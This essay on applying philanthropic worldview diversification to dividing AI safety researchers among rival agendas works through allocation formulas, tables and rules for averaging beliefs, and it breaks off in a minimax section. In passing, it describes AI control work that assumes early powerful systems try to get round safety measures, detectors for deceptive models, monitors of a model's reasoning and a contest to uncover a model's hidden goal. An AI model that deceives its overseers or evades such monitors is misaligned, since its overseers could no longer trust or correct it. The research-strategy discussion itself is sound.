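# Worldview diversification as a way to allocate AI safety researchers across rival views of the problem

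## What is worldview diversification, and how could it apply to researchers?

Worldview diversification is a practice from philanthropy. A funder that finds several conflicting sets of beliefs plausible puts substantial money behind each, instead of backing only its best guess. Anyone with influence over what AI safety researchers do faces a similar choice. AI safety research is technical work meant to keep future AI systems from doing great unintended harm. People in the field disagree about where that harm would come from, and so about what to work on.

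Suppose the field had 100 researchers. Sixty think that present training methods nearly suffice. Developers already get chatbots to behave by rewarding good answers, and these researchers expect careful versions of that method to work on far stronger systems. Twenty-five expect such methods to fail as systems get stronger and are looking for replacements. The other fifteen suspect that the problem may be unsolvable, at least in the time available, and would rather find out whether it is than improve methods they expect to fail. The fifteen are mostly wasting their time if the sixty are right, but if the fifteen are right, most of the field is refining methods that will fail and may be giving developers false confidence. A funder or the head of a training programme could steer every newcomer to the camp that looks most likely to be right, or spread newcomers across all the camps and decide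 how many each should get.

### The doctrine in philanthropy

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described the practice in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). Open Philanthropy was choosing among causes, and the comparisons tended to be very lopsided. One of Karnofsky's examples compares a malaria charity with campaigns to get hens out of cages. The charity could save a year of human life for about $100. The campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar, which Karnofsky converted, very roughly, into a year of hen life per cent. The campaigns therefore do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year counts the same as a person's, and none if hens have no moral importance. Most values in between also heavily favour one side.

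A worldview, in Karnofsky's sense, is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. Uncertainty between worldviews is a mix of empirical uncertainty (how many hens a campaign spares), moral uncertainty (how much a hen's suffering counts) and methodological uncertainty (how to reason when the first two are so uncertain), and the three are hard to separate. One can assign a ten per cent chance that a chicken counts a tenth as much as a person and calculate an expected value, but it is unclear how much to trust a calculation when most of its inputs are guesses.

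Karnofsky takes seriously the alternative of picking the best guess and sticking to it. A philanthropist who achieves nothing does not go bankrupt, so Open Philanthropy had no investor's reason to hedge. His case for spreading money across worldviews depends on two conditions. First, the funder must be highly uncertain and find several worldviews highly plausible, to the point where better thinking about the same information could make any of them look best. Second, returns must diminish strongly, so that each further dollar behind one worldview does much less good than the dollars before it. For causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, Karnofsky guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year would cover the best opportunities, and that ten times the money would do only about twice the good. His other reasons included the ability to change course later and an argument about what people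 with different values would agree to in advance.

Worldview diversification does not imply equal shares, and Karnofsky offered no formula for unequal ones. Open Philanthropy kept adding resources to a cause until returns fell sharply, or until the resources would clearly do more elsewhere. Karnofsky thought that people giving $100 or even $100,000 a year should not diversify, presumably because sums of that size never run into diminishing returns. He thought the same of people highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

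Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and published a new explainer of the doctrine at about the same time, according to Klemin's *Coefficient Giving Newsletter* (2025). The organisation has given away some $7 billion, most of it from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, as Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The explainer, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, names four worldviews:

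- Global Health and Wellbeing, which favours measurable gains, often for the world's poorest people.
- Global Catastrophic Risk, which favours preventing unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm.
- Scientific and Technological Progress, which favours improvements in discovery and innovation that compound over time.
- Animal-Inclusive, which extends moral concern beyond humans.

Coefficient Giving generally divides resources among these worldviews according to how credible it finds each one overall. It accepts that the result will not maximise impact by any single standard, and it does not claim to have a precise formula.

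In 2016, Karnofsky put the argument from expected value first. Coefficient Giving now considers moral disagreement the most compelling reason to diversify, because it holds that worldviews which differ over whose welfare counts may have no common scale. Its AI safety grants are part of its work on global catastrophic risks, so the four-way split affects how much money goes to AI safety and how much to hen welfare, but does not settle who should work on what within AI safety.

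### Agendas and the beliefs behind them

Researchers work on different research agendas, which are lines of work with their own methods and assumptions about where the danger lies. The research consultancy Arb Research catalogues dozens of them in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). The boundaries between these agendas are loose, and the people working on one may share a method, an aim, or just the same leaders.

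Four examples show how research agendas rest on different beliefs. Iterative alignment means adjusting a language model by optimising its outputs. It depends on the belief that progress will be fairly smooth and that it will be hard for a model to deceive its trainers at the first attempt. Researchers in AI control are more pessimistic, and assume that early powerful systems are actively trying to get round safety measures. They design procedures for getting useful work out of such systems anyway, which makes sense only if people can still contain them. Sparse coding is a branch of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Its researchers break a model's internal activity into simple components that a person can read, because they believe deception would show up among them. Researchers on the learning-theoretic agenda seek a mathematical theory of agents that covers both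 humans and machines. This agenda appeals to people who believe that training has deep problems which only better theory will fix.

Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people work on iterative alignment, 50 to 100 on sparse coding and three on the learning-theoretic agenda. Proportions like these are a staffing ratio. The figures are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. One reader complained that the entry on their own group listed outputs under invented titles. The figure for iterative alignment also includes the post-training teams at most large AI companies, many of whose members would probably describe their job as making a better product. Even so, no plausible correction would eliminate the gap between iterative alignment and the learning-theoretic agenda.

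A researcher's choice of agenda usually depends on a crux, a disputed claim that would change their view of what people should work on if they changed their mind about it. One long-standing crux is whether future AI systems will resemble present ones. Viktoriya Krakovna discussed it in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), using the example of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Present systems of this kind often find ways to collect the reward without doing the task. If future systems learn the same way, they will do this more cleverly, and experiments on today's systems should teach researchers something about how to prevent it. A researcher who stops expecting the resemblance has more reason to move from experiments to theory, either deriving safety properties from first principles or asking what other designs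 would be safe. Krakovna points out, however, that tests on current systems might still teach general lessons even if later systems work differently.

Eight months after Karnofsky's post, Krakovna was already arguing that different teams should work under different assumptions, because nobody knows how future systems will be designed. On this view, a research agenda is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. Krakovna therefore defended the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's controversial theoretical work, since no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions. This test is a weaker guide than Karnofsky's conditions, though, because it gives a reason to have someone working under each reasonable assumption but no way to tell whether that should be three people or 300.

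A research agenda tends to rest on several cruxes at once. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's approach and say what each implies for the research. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which they define as a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.) They see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI at human level, so they do not rely on human overseers alone. They find it plausible that such systems will arrive by 2030, so they prefer measures that developers can quickly add to current training. They also assume approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities will not jump suddenly if the computing power and effort behind them rise gradually. They can therefore test their methods step by step and do not have to handle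 arbitrarily capable systems now. They grant that other approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time. In Karnofsky's terms, this set of assumptions is a worldview, except that it favors a kind of research rather than a kind of giving. The case for theoretical work would be much stronger without the continuity assumption, or if the timeline were thirty years longer.

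People hold such beliefs with different degrees of confidence. A researcher might give continuity a probability of 80 per cent before reading a new set of experiments and 65 per cent after. The 80 per cent is the researcher's prior, the probability before the evidence under discussion arrives, and the 65 per cent is the researcher's credence, the probability now. Two people can draw equally sensible lessons from the same experiments and still disagree because their priors were far apart. A survey of all 100 researchers' credences on continuity, timelines and a few other cruxes would produce a belief map, which records how views are distributed and which ones tend to go together. The belief map can differ from the staffing ratio, which counts people at work, because people also go where the jobs are.

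### Dividing people instead of money

The field is no longer obviously short of money. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by the head of that programme, who also wrote that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. These sums are much larger than Karnofsky's tens of millions a year. Either the field has grown enough to absorb more money before returns fall off, or the funder now accepts lower returns because the danger looks closer. In both cases, a funder that wants to back a neglected agenda may easily find the money but hardly anyone who can do the work.

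Unlike dollars, researchers are not interchangeable, because they have particular skills. Someone who has spent five years training language models cannot simply become the fourth person on the learning-theoretic agenda, which needs a mathematician. Researchers also have their own worldviews. A grant is just as useful if the donor doubts the agenda it funds, but a researcher who thinks an agenda is hopeless will probably do the work badly or leave.

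A foundation decides where its money goes, but a funder or employer can usually only push towards a given split of researchers across views, because scientists largely decide for themselves what to study. In *The Direction of Biomedical Science* (2016), the economist Kyle Myers wrote of medical research that those in charge of universities and public research seldom assign scientists to topics, and instead change the incentives and hope that scientists respond. Control can be limited in companies too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in the interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything." He was answering a question about one unusual employee, and a chief executive who controls hiring and computing budgets has more influence than the remark suggests.

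Getting researchers to change topics can be expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how scientists respond to grants aimed at particular topics, and found that moving a scientist even slightly takes substantial funding. He also found that the benefits may more than offset the extra cost, because more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), which covers both science and patenting, found that the impact of new work falls steeply the further researchers move from their earlier work, and that this penalty has grown over five decades. It appeared even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers had an excellent reason to move.

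Steering newcomers instead of veterans does not fully avoid the costs of switching fields. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that people who switch discipline face a penalty even when applying to doctoral programmes, before they have much expertise or reputation to lose. Those who enrol are less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. The paper also finds suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline, which a training programme could supply, removes about three quarters of the admissions penalty.

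These studies concern science in general, and many moves within AI safety are short. An engineer who goes from sparse coding to AI control, for example, keeps most of the same tools. But neighbouring agendas often share their main assumptions too. Diversification would call for moves between worldviews, such as from experiments on current models to the mathematics of agents, and these are more likely to be long.

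A single researcher is in the position of Karnofsky's small donor, because one career is too little to cause diminishing returns in most agendas. Splitting that career among four agendas would also mean learning four sets of skills. *Rethinking the value of working on AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends worldview diversification to people early in their careers, but it addresses whether they should work directly on AI safety, not which agenda they should choose. The field or a large employer can diversify across agendas while each researcher specialises.

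The last difference is that the three camps of sixty, twenty-five and fifteen researchers want the same outcome and disagree mostly about facts, whereas no experiment can show how much a hen matters. The camps differ over whether capabilities will jump, whether training will hold, and how much time is left, and evidence on some of these questions arrives every year. They also disagree about how much an argument from first principles should count against a run of successful experiments, and about some moral questions, such as how much delay a given reduction in risk would justify. But their shared aim gives them a common measure, at least in principle, so Coefficient Giving's current moral argument applies much less here. A case for spreading researchers across the camps has to rely on Karnofsky's older conditions. An outsider who cannot tell which camp is right easily meets the plausibility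 condition. The condition about diminishing returns is harder to judge, because it is unclear whether the sixty-first person to join the largest camp would add much less than the sixteenth to join the smallest.

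## Does uncertainty by itself justify spreading researchers out?

In a 2022 series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that the AI safety field should not rely entirely on its favourite approach. They borrowed the argument from finance, where investors hold many assets so that no single failure can ruin them. They accepted that an individual researcher often does best to pick the approach with the highest expected value. But if everyone reasons that way and their judgements are highly correlated, most of the field ends up on a few approaches and has little to fall back on when those fail.

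They thought something like this had already happened. Safety researchers had put a very large share of their effort into reinforcement learning, which a few of the first people in the field may have considered the most promising path to AGI. Few safety researchers had been working on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. The wider machine learning community was concentrating on it, and it came to look at least as promising as reinforcement learning.

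An interpretability researcher replied in the comments that the comparison with finance was mistaken. Investors accept a lower average return in exchange for less spread between good and bad outcomes. People working on AI safety are trying to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, so a plan that is certain to lower the probability by five percentage points is worth no more to them than a gamble with even odds of lowering it by ten points or not at all.

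Suppose that exactly one of two agendas rests on true assumptions, that nobody knows which, and that 100 researchers on the right one would cut the probability of catastrophe by ten points. If 50 researchers would achieve half as much as 100, a field that sends everyone to one agenda has an even chance of a ten-point cut, which is worth five points on average. A field that splits its researchers evenly gets a five-point cut for certain, so neither plan is better. Now suppose that the first 50 researchers find the easier results and cut the probability by seven points. The split is then worth seven points, while sending everyone to one agenda is still worth five. The uncertainty is the same in both cases, so the split does better in the second only because extra researchers add less.

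Hendrycks and Woodside may therefore have been right to want researchers spread out, but variance is the wrong reason. Diminishing returns explain their example better. So few people were working on the safety of deep learning that the next few to start would probably have achieved more than the same number added to a crowded agenda.

Karnofsky also rejected the investor's reason for diversifying, but he thought lower variance had one use, which was to help a funder assess its own judgement. A funder that backs a single long shot will probably never see a success, even if the bet was wise, so it cannot tell whether it chose well. With ten very different long shots, it can reasonably hope for one or two hits, and having none would be some evidence of a mistake. He thought the benefit was limited, because ten is still a small number of bets and the same people's reasoning is behind all of them.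 The commenter also leaned towards a diverse portfolio because of what the field would learn from it, but found the case far from obvious.

### How returns determine the split

To put numbers on this argument, we can give each agenda a weight, *w*, that combines the probability that its assumptions hold with its leverage, which is how much research would change the outcome if they do. The most probable view need not have the largest weight. In an example from Karnofsky, the best worldview to bet on has only a 20 per cent chance of being right, but if it is right, acting on it would do more than 100 times as much good as acting on any other.

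Let *n* be the number of researchers on an agenda. A simple way to describe diminishing returns is to suppose that these researchers produce a value of *w* × *n*^*a*, where *a* lies between 0 and 1. If *a* were exactly 1, doubling the staff would double the value. At 0.5, doubling the staff multiplies the value by only about 1.4. With N researchers in all, the best split maximises

w₁n₁^a + w₂n₂^a + w₃n₃^a + …, where n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = N.

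At the best split, nobody could add more by moving to another agenda. The marginal value, which is the extra good done by one more researcher, must therefore be the same everywhere. For one agenda it is the derivative, a × w × n^(a−1). Setting this equal for two agendas and rearranging gives

n₁ / n₂ = (w₁ / w₂)^(1/(1−a)).

Each agenda's staff is proportional to w^(1/(1−a)), where *w* is the agenda's weight. As *a* approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the share of researchers on the agenda with the largest weight approaches 100%. As *a* approaches 0, the exponent approaches 1, and each agenda's share of researchers approaches its share of the total weight.

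Logarithmic returns, where every doubling of staff adds the same amount of value, also make the best shares match the weights. The marginal value of staff on an agenda with weight *w* and *n* researchers is then *w*/*n*, which is equal across agendas only if *n* is proportional to *w*. Staffing in proportion to weight is therefore a special case, and under any milder form of diminishing returns in this family, the top agenda should get a larger share than its weight. Staffing in proportion to credence also requires all the agendas to have equal leverage, so a survey of beliefs can provide the weights by itself only if that assumption holds.

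The table shows the formula's results for 100 researchers and three agendas with weights of 60, 30 and 10. The last two columns show how much value two simpler plans lose relative to the best split.

| *a* | Gain from doubling an agenda's staff | Best split | Loss if all 100 join the top agenda | Loss if the split is 60, 30, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 23% | 69, 26, 5 | 23% | under 1% |
| 0.50 | 41% | 78, 20, 2 | 12% | 3% |
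| 0.80 | 74% | 97, 3, 0 | under 1% | 12% |

The weights are the same in every row, so the planners are equally unsure in each about which agenda is right. If leverage is equal, they give the top agenda a 60 per cent chance. In the bottom row they should still put nearly everybody on it. In the top row, full concentration loses almost a quarter of the value, but it hardly matters whether the top agenda gets 69 researchers or 60. A planner who does not know *a* would do fairly well with the proportional split, which never loses more than 12 per cent in these three cases.

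The 0.30 comes from Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money for a cause would do about twice the good, since 10^0.30 is about 2. His example has ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the rest. Suppose there are ten units of money, and one unit spent on any of the other nine worldviews does one unit of good. Spending all ten units on the best worldview does 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while spending one on each does 5 + 9 = 14. Karnofsky stopped there because he only wanted to show that spreading can beat concentrating, but the formula gives a better split. Five raised to the power 1/(1−*a*) is about 10, so the best worldview should get ten times as much as each of the others, or 10/19 of the total. That does about 15.7 units of good.

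None of this arithmetic requires uncertainty. It would come out the same if everyone knew the value of all ten options exactly.

Uncertainty does affect the weights, as Karnofsky's second version of the example shows. In this version the estimates contain mistakes. One of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000, and another is worth nothing. By his calculation, the even split now does at least 1,008 units of good, and concentrating on the apparent favourite does about 208. This is because each worldview has a one-in-ten chance of being the one worth 1,000, which adds 100 to every weight and makes the original difference between five and one small by comparison. The favourite's weight becomes 104, and the others are each about 101.

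When the weights are this close, an even split is nearly ideal if returns diminish. If returns were constant, putting all ten units behind the favourite would do slightly more good on average than the even split, 1,040 units of good against 1,011. So when it is deeply uncertain which agenda is best, spreading people out may give up very little expected good, but it is better than concentrating them only if returns diminish.

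The requirement of equal marginal values also counts against permanent quotas. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) finds that giving each cause a set amount of money per year leads a funder to inconsistent relative values from one year to the next. The same can happen with researchers. Suppose a training programme reserves 50 places a year for each of two agendas, A and B. In the first year, A has unusually many good projects, so one more place there would be worth three units, while the last place in B is worth one. In the second year, the values are reversed. If B's supporters lend A a place in the first year and get one back in the second, each side gives up one unit and gains three.

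Sempere adds that finding such trades would not be trivial, since it would probably take more work on estimating and comparing values across areas. More elaborate diversification, such as letting the worldviews trade with each other, could probably avoid the flaw. For a training programme, the simplest remedy may be to start with its planned shares and adjust them to the quality of the projects on offer.

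### Cases that break the formula

The formula assumes that the first researchers to join an agenda add the most. The commenter who criticised Hendrycks and Woodside doubted this. Research is very hard for someone alone in a field, so the second and third people may well add more than the first. It is also plausible that alignment work reduces the risk of catastrophe only once it is fully mature, which may take many people.

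In an extreme case, two agendas each need 60 people to achieve anything, and the field has 100. An even split would achieve nothing, so everyone should join the agenda with the larger weight, even if the weights are 51 and 49. The commenter concluded that if returns do increase in this way, the field should work only on the kind of system most likely to become AGI.

But a threshold does not always rule out diversification. If each agenda needed only 40 people, a field of 100 could staff both, and if each needed 60, a field of 300 could staff five. A planner should therefore staff each agenda to at least its minimum or not at all. The split of 69, 26 and 5 would be bad if five people are too few to make progress, because those five would do more good in one of the larger groups.

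In practice nobody knows where the thresholds are, and this uncertainty brings back diminishing returns. Suppose an agenda needs between 1 and 1,000 people, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the requirement is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000. Ten people then have a one-in-three chance of being enough, and 100 people have a two-in-three chance. Each tenfold increase adds the same amount to the chance of success, so expected returns are logarithmic. If the same holds for the other agendas, the best split is once again proportional to weight.

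In this case, uncertainty about how hard each problem is does favour a spread, whichever camp is right. But that uncertainty has to cover several orders of magnitude, so someone confident that an agenda needs between 50 and 70 people should plan as if the agenda had a threshold.

Some agendas are useful only in combination. Hendrycks and Woodside expected many of the factors behind safety to multiply each other, so that ignoring one in effect multiplies the rest by zero. Suppose one team is building a detector for deceptive models, another is working out what a company should do when the detector goes off, and neither result is useful alone. If the value of their work is the product of the two team sizes, splitting 100 researchers 50–50 gives 2,500, 90–10 gives 900, and 100–0 gives nothing. An even split is best however likely one thinks the whole plan is to work, because that probability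 scales the value of every split equally.

This is a good argument for mixing skills, but it gives little support to worldview diversification. The detector and the response belong to the same plan and share its assumptions, whereas rival camps mostly do not need each other's results. If present training methods nearly suffice, the people who adopt them do not need a proof that the problem is unsolvable. Nor will refining those methods keep anyone safe if the problem is unsolvable.

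Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wants several approaches for a related reason. In a July 2025 interview published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin summarised Nanda's view that no single approach will guarantee that a model is safe. Nanda prefers the "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention, in which people stack several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. He told Wiblin that "we need a portfolio of different things".

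Suppose a tool for reading a model's internals misses one deceptive model in ten, and a monitor for the model's written reasoning also misses one in ten. If the misses are independent, the two together miss only one in 100. Adding staff to the first team instead might, with luck, reduce its misses to one in 20. Adding the second safeguard is therefore better as long as the first is hard to improve, which is another instance of diminishing returns. The calculation also depends on independence, because two safeguards that miss exactly the same deceptive models are no better than one.

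Whole agendas can also fail together. When the values of agendas simply add up, as in the formula, correlation does not affect the expected total. It matters when a second success would add nothing to the first, as in the philosopher Philip Kitcher's model of how scientists divide their labour. Suppose two agendas each have a 30 per cent chance of solving the problem. If the chances are independent, at least one agenda succeeds 51 per cent of the time. If both depend on the same assumption and always succeed or fail together, the figure is 30 per cent. If they depend on opposite assumptions and can never both succeed, it is 60 per cent.

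A field that is uncertain about a disputed assumption gains most from funding agendas on both sides of it. A funder could back ten agendas with different names and methods, but if they all shared Google DeepMind's assumption that AI capabilities will improve without large, sudden jumps, the funder would still be relying on a single view of that question.

Diminishing returns also fail to justify an even split when the options differ enough in weight. In Karnofsky's example, an even split beats concentration only while the best option is less than nine times as good as each of the others. If it is 100 times as good, concentration does 200 units of good and the even split does 109. The best split then gives about 99 out of 100 researchers to the top option and one to the other nine combined. Karnofsky and Coefficient Giving both accept that their argument from expected value is much weaker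 in such a case.

Karnofsky doubted that his own choices looked like this. He knew of people who would focus on the far future even if the arguments for doing so were 99 per cent likely to be misguided, because the stakes are so high if the arguments are right. He did not fully trust such calculations, so he tended to see the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable. Someone who trusts the calculations more could reasonably reject that judgement.

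Within AI safety, credences alone will rarely produce a gap of 100 to one between camps, since a camp with a 60 per cent chance of being right is only six times as likely to be right as one with a 10 per cent chance. Differences in leverage could be much larger. If present methods nearly suffice, developers may make their systems safe without extra safety researchers, and one more person would change very little. Someone who thinks this the most likely scenario might still want most researchers to work as if it were false, because their work could then affect the outcome. Leverage can also be low on pessimistic views, since no effort will solve an unsolvable problem, although finding out in time that it is unsolvable could be very valuable.

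### Evidence on diminishing returns in AI safety

The right amount of spreading depends heavily on how fast returns fall, and there is very little evidence about that. The figure of 0.30 was a rough intuition about money for entire causes. For staff, Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time person on a cause, with one to three others who knew enough to give useful feedback, and expected rapidly diminishing returns beyond that. But he was writing about grantmakers, who choose among other people's projects. Researchers who have to run their own experiments can probably add many more people to an agenda before returns fall off.

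The 2022 commenter was unsure whether returns to safety researchers had started to diminish, because the field was so small compared with machine learning as a whole. Parts of the field have grown a lot since. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that includes sparse coding, grew from probably a handful of people to potentially hundreds in about five years, according to Wiblin's introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda.

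Nanda now thinks interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research. His explanations, in Wiblin's summary, are that people find the idea of understanding alien minds romantic, that interpretability has better teaching materials than newer areas of safety, and that a beginner needs less computing power than in most machine learning research. None of these has much to do with how useful one more person would be, so it would not be surprising if too many had joined. Nanda helped to build the field and still recruits for it, which makes his opinion more credible than the same remark from a rival. It is still one person's opinion, and nobody seems to have measured the marginal value of another interpretability researcher.

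The field's experience with sparse autoencoders, the main tool of the sparse coding agenda, offers some indirect support. They were the field's biggest bet. For one family of models, Nanda's team used 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3. Yet a much simpler tool, the linear probe, did better at finding concepts that researchers already had in mind, such as whether a prompt is harmful. A linear probe looks for a pattern in the model's internal numbers that goes with the concept, and it needs little enough computing power to run every time someone uses the model. Sparse autoencoders did have successes, and a team that used them won a contest to discover a model's hidden goal.

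If a simple method gets much of the benefit early on, later and more elaborate work has less left to add, as we would expect if *a* were low. But the comparison is between two techniques, so it doesn't show how much the hundredth interpretability researcher would add. That researcher might have spent the time on probes, or invented something better than either technique.

Nanda's view of interpretability's prospects has also changed, from a low chance of an incredibly big deal to a high chance of a medium big deal. That change would matter to an investor, but it may not affect staffing for someone who wants only to reduce expected risk, since a 10 per cent chance of 90 units and a 90 per cent chance of 10 units have the same expected value. Nanda also doesn't want the field to shrink drastically. He thinks AI safety as a whole has far too few people for its importance, so interpretability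 could be crowded relative to other agendas and still have room for more researchers.

Returns probably diminish faster in some agendas than in others. *Pragmatic AI Safety* points out that research without an established framework "is not highly scalable to many researchers". Ordinary machine learning research has shared benchmarks and methods, so it can absorb newcomers more easily. Each agenda would then have its own value of *a* in the formula, and these values can affect the best split more than the weights do.

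Suppose that the first researcher on each of two agendas would be equally valuable, but that the exponent *a* is 0.3 for the first agenda and 0.7 for the second. The best split of 500 researchers puts about four on the first agenda and the rest on the second. If the field doubled to 1,000, the first agenda should get only one or two more. Arb Research's estimates for the learning-theoretic agenda and iterative alignment are similarly lopsided, at three people and more than 500. Because the exponents are invented, this resemblance does not show that either agenda has the right number of people, but the example does show that a huge gap in staff is not enough to prove neglect.

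The formula also leaves out differences in skill. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that people from his field are unusually good at working with a model's internals, for instance to steer a model so that it does not think it is being tested, and at investigating in depth why a model behaves as it does. Someone who is twice as productive in interpretability as in agent theory should move to theory only if an hour of equally skilled work is worth more than twice as much there. The 2022 commenter made a similar point, having been much more productive in interpretability than in anything else. Newcomers have usually specialised less, so the formula is a better guide to where they should go than to whether established researchers should move.

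## What rule can divide researchers when the camps share no probabilities?

The allocation formula needs a single agreed weight for each agenda, and rival camps may not agree on these weights. Suppose a coordinator has 100 researchers to place and consults two camps. The optimists think there is a 90 per cent chance that present training methods, carefully improved, will keep much stronger systems safe. The pessimists put the chance at 20 per cent and want researchers to look for replacements. Suppose also that exactly one of the two agendas can work, and that *n* researchers working on that agenda would cut the probability of catastrophe by √*n* percentage points. All 100 would cut it by ten points, and 50 would cut it by about seven.

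With returns like these, the best split under the formula is proportional to the squares of the weights. The optimists would put 99 researchers on improving present methods and 1 on replacements, while the pessimists would put 6 on improvement and 94 on replacements. The optimists expect a cut of 9.1 points from their own split and 3.2 from the pessimists' split. The pessimists expect a cut of 8.2 points from their own split and 2.8 from the optimists' split. Both expect 7.1 points from an even split.

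### Averaging the camps' beliefs

The coordinator could average the two credences and plan as if the result were one person's belief. The simple average is 55 per cent, which gives a split of 60 to 40 in favour of improvement. If 70 per cent of the field are optimists and the coordinator instead weights the camps by size, the average is 69 per cent and the split is 83 to 17. This change in weights moves 23 researchers, and the coordinator can't determine from either camp's beliefs which weights are right.

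In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2016) argues against what economists call the Pareto principle, which here would require a good average to endorse whatever all the camps agree on. Mongin's example is a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want their old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods and people to end it. The others treasure that way of life and expect only a little extra convenience. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and thinks it gives an outside organisation no reason to build the bridge.

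Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give the example of a duel in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Each of two men values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. Both therefore want to fight. But whoever wins, the average of the two men's values is −2, so a coordinator who averaged their values and their beliefs separately would stop the duel.

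Any general rule runs into trouble when the camps share no probabilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts that economists proved decades ago that, if a group's members hold different beliefs, the group cannot maximise expected utility and respect every unanimous preference without some form of dictatorship. The paper finds a similar impossibility even for groups that may leave some options unranked. Gilboa and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the group to respect unanimous preferences only when all members assign the same probabilities to the relevant outcomes. They show that the group must then average its members' views, with one weighted sum for beliefs and another for values.

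The optimists and pessimists are in a better position than the duellists because both want to prevent catastrophe. When people have exactly the same aim, any weighted average of their complete beliefs endorses whatever they all endorse. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proposes respecting agreement between people with the same tastes, even if they reach it from different probabilities.

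Even when camps share an aim, their agreement is not always trustworthy. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which two groups with opposite preferences both support a two-thirds voting rule, because each believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side. Suppose our two camps consider surveying the field and letting the winning camp choose the split. If each is 90 per cent sure of winning, the optimists expect 8.5 points from this plan and the pessimists 7.7. Both therefore prefer it to an even split, even though at least one camp must be badly wrong about its popularity.

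A coordinator who averaged the beliefs one question at a time would give each camp an even chance of winning and would expect only 5.8 points. Averaging the complete beliefs would favour the survey, but for a bad reason. Each camp thinks it is both right and popular, so in the average, popularity becomes evidence of being right, even if neither camp thinks it is.

Averages can also go wrong on purely factual questions when people have different evidence. Mongin's example is an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back, then estimate the chance that they drew an even number of white balls in total. If one ball in 20 is white, someone who has drawn a white one puts this chance at 5 per cent, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. If both people say 5 per cent, the average is 5 per cent too.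 But both would say 5 per cent only if both had drawn white, in which case the total is certain to be even.

In this example, the two people correct the mistake once they hear each other's estimates and reconsider. The optimists might similarly have unpublished training results that the pessimists have never seen, and the pessimists might have studied failures that are new to the optimists. A coordinator should therefore circulate the estimates, and preferably the evidence behind them, before averaging them.

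*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses geometric averaging as a partial remedy. Suppose one person knows that the first of three horses cannot win a race, and another knows that the second cannot. An ordinary average gives the third horse a 50 per cent chance, although together they know it will win. The geometric method multiplies the two probabilities for each horse, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to one, which correctly gives the third horse 100 per cent. For our two camps, it gives present methods a 60 per cent chance and a split of 69 to 31. But anyone who gives a possibility zero probability rules it out, however sure the others are.

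### Limiting the worst mistake

A coordinator who does not trust any of these averages could use a minimax rule, which needs no probabilities, only a best and a worst case for each agenda. For each split, the coordinator works out the largest possible regret, meaning the gap between what the researchers achieve and what they could have achieved if the coordinator had known the facts. The coordinator then chooses the split whose largest regret is smallest.

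The rule spreads researchers out even if returns are constant. Suppose each researcher on the agenda that works cuts the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Anyone who maximises expected value will then put all 100 researchers on one agenda. With *n* researchers on improvement, the regret is 0.1 × (100 − *n*) points if improvement works and 0.1 × *n* points if replacement does. The rule picks *n* = 50 because that minimises the larger of the two regrets, making both five points.

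The two agendas can have different best cases. If all 100 researchers could cut the probability by up to *U* percentage points through improvement or up to *V* through replacement, and either agenda might prove worthless, the share for improvement is *U*/(*U* + *V*). With best cases of ten points for improvement and 30 for replacement, 25 researchers go to improvement and 75 to replacement.

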